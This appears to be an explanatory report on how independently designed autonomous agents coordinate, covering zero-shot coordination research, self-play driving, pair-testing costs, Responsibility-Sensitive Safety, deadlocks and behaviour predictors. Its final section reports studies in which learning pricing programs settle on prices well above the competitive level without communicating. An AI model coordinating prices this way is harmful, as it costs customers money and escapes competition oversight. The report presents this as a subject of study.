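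This is encouraging for companies that agree on a method and then program it separately. But one team wrote all the variants, and Wolski and colleagues say that independent versions would be prohibitively expensive. They tested only one game and one method. They also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster at several levels, so a good average can hide pairs that do not work together. They cite a 2025 result in which one training setting, which controls how much randomness an agent keeps, noticeably changed cross-play for another method.

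Rival companies may not use the same method. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes ordinary cross-play from a harder test that pairs agents produced by different algorithms. It sorts existing methods into those that avoid arbitrary conventions, as Other-Play does, and those that train an agent with a varied population of partners.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with varied partners often does not prepare an agent for new ones. Its method blocks some situations in the training world, creating many altered versions of that world and exposing the agent to partners that play imperfectly. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, including with human partners.

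In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead reward agents for attending to the same conspicuous objects, which then serve as focal points. They report that this works better than methods that only discourage arbitrary conventions. On a street, it would work only if both cars' sensors picked out the same objects, and the collision at Victorville shows how easily two cars can differ on that.

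Vehicles also lose sight of each other behind parked vans and buildings. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to estimate where a hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. On three simulated tasks, their method had the highest average score of those they compared. As described, it does not need to determine whether the partner is a person or a machine.

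Each team reports success, but each chose its own tests and comparison methods, so the results do not identify a single best method. They do show that engineers can make agents much more compatible with unfamiliar partners than self-play alone does. The partners in these tests were simulated agents or people playing games, so it has not yet been shown that two companies' vehicles would be compatible.

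### Drivers that trained with their own copies

Researchers have also trained simulated drivers by self-play and then put them in traffic the drivers had not trained with. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes one such driver that was in 15 collisions with vehicles in the CARLA simulator.

| Type of collision | Number |
|---|---|
| Side-swipe | 5 |
| In the oncoming lane while overtaking | 3 |
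| Other vehicle hit it from behind | 3 |
| Did not yield at a four-way stop | 2 |
| Other vehicle drove head-on into oncoming traffic | 1 |
| Vehicles already touching at the start | 1 |

The two collisions at four-way stops are the clearest sign of a missing convention. Copies of one driver can cross in any order that suits them, but the simulator's traffic followed its own order. The last type in the table was a fault of the simulation, and other vehicles probably caused several of the rest. The figures do not give a failure rate because they leave out the number of encounters.

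A little human data can lead drivers trained by self-play to adopt habits that others share. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained only by self-play went very fast and swerved around other traffic. With 30 minutes of human driving data added to the training, they left larger gaps, stopped cutting in and yielded at intersections. They also collided less often and less severely. Adding more than 30 minutes of data did not make them more realistic.

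If two companies added human driving data from the same city, their cars might become more compatible with each other as well as with people, although the experiment did not test this. Data from different places could make the cars less compatible, as it did for the language models that had learned US and Indian driving rules.

### How pair tests multiply

The direct way to find out how two designs behave together is to test them together. With n designs there are n(n − 1)/2 mixed pairs, so 10 designs make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. If 10 companies have one design each, every software update by one company means that nine pairs must be tested again. If all 10 update once a month, one after another, that adds up to 90 pair tests a month.

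To show with 95% confidence that a pair fails less than once in 1,000 meetings, engineers need about 3,000 meetings without a failure. Testing all 45 pairs therefore takes about 135,000 meetings, and each update requires about 27,000 more. Simulation makes this feasible, but only if rival developers share their software and the simulator is realistic enough.

Testing every pair of designs can still miss failures that involve three or more machines, such as the chains of avoidance manoeuvres among Starlink satellites. With ten designs, there are 120 different groups of three to test.

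Testing ten designs against a common reference robot would take 10 tests, instead of the 45 needed to test every pair, and updating one design would mean repeating only one test. Suppose the reference robot always keeps right. If A and B each succeed in 99% of meetings with it, both keep right 99% of the time, and by the formula at the start of this section they should succeed with each other 98% of the time. This calculation again assumes that both designs behave the same way with every partner. A design that does well with the reference robot might still do badly with one that wavers.

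### A guarantee based on assumed behaviour

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that each car can follow on its own. They prove that no collisions occur if every car follows these rules. They reject mileage as a way to prove safety because a car would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start again if a single line of its planning code changed.

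Consider a car that is following another. The front car may suddenly brake as hard as B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.375 metres before it reacts, by which time it is doing 16.5 m/s, and it needs another 34.03 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.06 metres. The safe distance is therefore

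7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06 ≈ 28 metres.

The proof works step by step through time. While the gap is larger than d, the cars cannot touch. When it shrinks to d, the rear car still has just enough room to react and stop, even in the worst case. RSS requires it to respond this way until the gap is safe again, and a stopped car must not set off while the gap is too small. The rules for sideways distance work the same way, and a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

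When all the lanes run the same way, a car can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, because the limits never contradict each other. At sea, however, a third ship can create contradictory duties. RSS limits can also contradict each other where roads meet at an angle, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add priority rules.

### Why the guarantee needs no recognition

The formula uses only the front car's speed and the hardest it might brake, B. The rear car is equally safe behind a human driver, a rival's robotaxi or a runaway van, as long as none of them brakes harder than B. Like the ORCA guarantee for mobile robots, the proof depends only on how the other party moves.

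Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes such rules as pairing an assumption with a guarantee. This removes much of the need to test systems in pairs, because each company shows that its own car follows the rules and repeats only that check after an update. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that the rules apply to all vehicles, but applies them from one car's perspective because that car does not control the others.

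The assumption has to be true, though. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 11.25 metres, and in the worst case the rear car needs almost three metres more than it has. This can realistically happen with machines, since a phantom obstacle can make one brake as hard as it can for no visible reason. But if the rear car assumed the front car could stop instantly, it would have to stay 42 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the numbers, so that all companies make the same assumptions.

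Recognition could allow smaller margins in some encounters. When two cars drive toward each other, the safe distance depends on how quickly both react. With the values above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that distance is 84 metres if the other driver reacts within 0.5 seconds, and 115 metres if the driver might take 1.5 seconds. A car that knew it was facing a machine with the shorter response time could safely go closer before braking. RSS allows different values for robots and people, but a company can also use the cautious value for everyone.

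RSS also covers cars that break the rules. If another car does not respond properly, a car following RSS must take evasive action when it can do so without causing another accident. It plans this action by assuming that the other car will continue its present motion. The same assumption makes two robots weave when both react, so this fallback is less dependable than the main guarantee.

### Two cars that obey the rules and still block each other

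RSS guarantees that cars do not collide, but not that they reach their destinations. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a street with parked cars along both sides. Both must brake to a stop. After that, each may stand still or back away, but neither may move forward while they are too close. Because no rule requires either car to reverse, they could remain there indefinitely.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) considers the same encounter in a corridor with a waiting bay. Either car can pull into the bay, but no safe following distance determines which one should.

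Guaranteeing progress takes more work and more agreement. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that has to pull over at a particular spot. The original RSS rules are necessary but do not ensure that the car gets there. An extension called goal-aware RSS splits the task into stages, such as changing lane twice and then stopping, and works backwards to find what must be true before each stage begins. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), this guarantees that the car reaches its goal and avoids collisions. Engineers have to derive the rules separately for each kind of scenario.

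A guarantee that covers everyone on the road requires a common procedure. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) argues that driverless cars would be much easier to predict if they all followed the same behavioural contract. *Rules of the Road: Safety and Liveness Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proposes a protocol that decides which car may take its intended action and which must take a less convenient one. It proves that if every car uses the protocol, cars are safe in all traffic, but progress for every car is guaranteed only when traffic is sparse.

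Engineers can search for deadlocks before cars reach the street. *CoSafe* (2026) draws an arrow from each stalled car to any car whose path overlaps its own. If the arrows form a loop, the cars are waiting for each other. A stalled car may no longer have a planned path, so *CoSafe* uses the one from just before the car stopped. *STCLocker* (2025) uses similar loops to generate traffic scenarios that steer several driverless cars toward a deadlock. It found significant weaknesses in how two different driving systems cooperated. These tools can detect a loop without information about how the cars' software works.

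### Predictors that learned from people

To do more than keep a safe distance, an automated car has to predict what others will do, and most of its training examples come from people. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) judged it infeasible to learn from data how automated cars interact with each other, because they so rarely met. Robotaxi fleets have since grown enough to supply some of that data, but a software update from a rival company can make the data outdated.

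A predictor trained on people can fail when two machines meet. Suppose that when a car hesitates at a narrow gap, human drivers coming the other way take the gap within five seconds 90% of the time. A robotaxi that has learned this will wait for the other car to go. If the other car is a robotaxi that has learned the same thing, it waits too. Each program's prediction would be a good one for a human driver, but it gives only a 10% chance to the other car still waiting after five seconds, which happens every time two such robotaxis meet.

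Tests on recorded traffic would not reveal this error, because the cars in a recording do not react to the car under test.

No published study seems to measure how much worse a predictor that learned from human drivers does on a rival company's cars than on people. But *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that automated cars drive differently from people, and that people adapt to them. Several studies covered by *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) found that people drive more steadily behind an automated car, and in one of them drivers kept shorter and less variable gaps. A predictor that learned from people driving among other people may therefore also be slightly wrong about people driving among robotaxis.

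The cause of these changes is uncertain. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* cites a study that attributes drivers' reactions to how much they trust the technology rather than to how the car drives. If that is right, drivers recognise that the car is automated and respond to that fact. The review also repeats a warning that data from automated cars' own sensors may be biased.

Human drivers also predict what other vehicles will do, mostly from experience with other human drivers. In a merging experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people collided in 1% of trials with another person (3 collisions) and 3% of trials with an automated car (11 collisions), a difference that was not statistically significant. They looked at the automated car for significantly longer and felt unsafe more often after meeting it, which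 suggests that they found it harder to predict.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) trained predictors on recordings of both human-driven and automated cars. The prediction errors for both followed the same type of distribution, in which large errors are more common than under a bell curve. This is some evidence that predicting machines is not a wholly different problem from predicting people. But these predictors had already learned from automated cars, which gives them an advantage over predictors that have not, and they predicted only a fifth of a second ahead.

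Many prediction errors do no harm, such as a robotaxi misjudging a car that is already driving away. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) proposes counting only the errors that made a robot perform worse than it could have. When the researchers retrained a predictor on the 23% of encounters where errors hurt the robot's performance most, it improved about as much as when they used all the data. A robotaxi company could use the same method to find encounters with rival companies' cars where prediction errors made its own car drive worse, even if its software had never labelled the other car as a machine.

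### Pricing programs that coordinate at customers' expense

Pricing programs can learn to coordinate in ways that harm others without recognising each other as machines. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program based its decisions only on the last pair of prices, with no information about who or what had set the other one, and both learned to charge well above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, programs that had learned together averaged 0.67. When the researchers stopped the learning and gave the programs new partners, the average fell to 0.13, and it was hardly higher for programs that had previously settled on the same price. In Calvano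 and colleagues' version of this test, the programs kept learning, and their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. What the programs had learned therefore hardly carried over to a new partner. Other evidence suggests that prices can rise without such a close fit between two programs. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods can reach high prices without learning to threaten or punish a rival. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both local competitors adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A competition authority that looked only for messages between rivals, or for programs that identify each other, could miss this kind of coordination.
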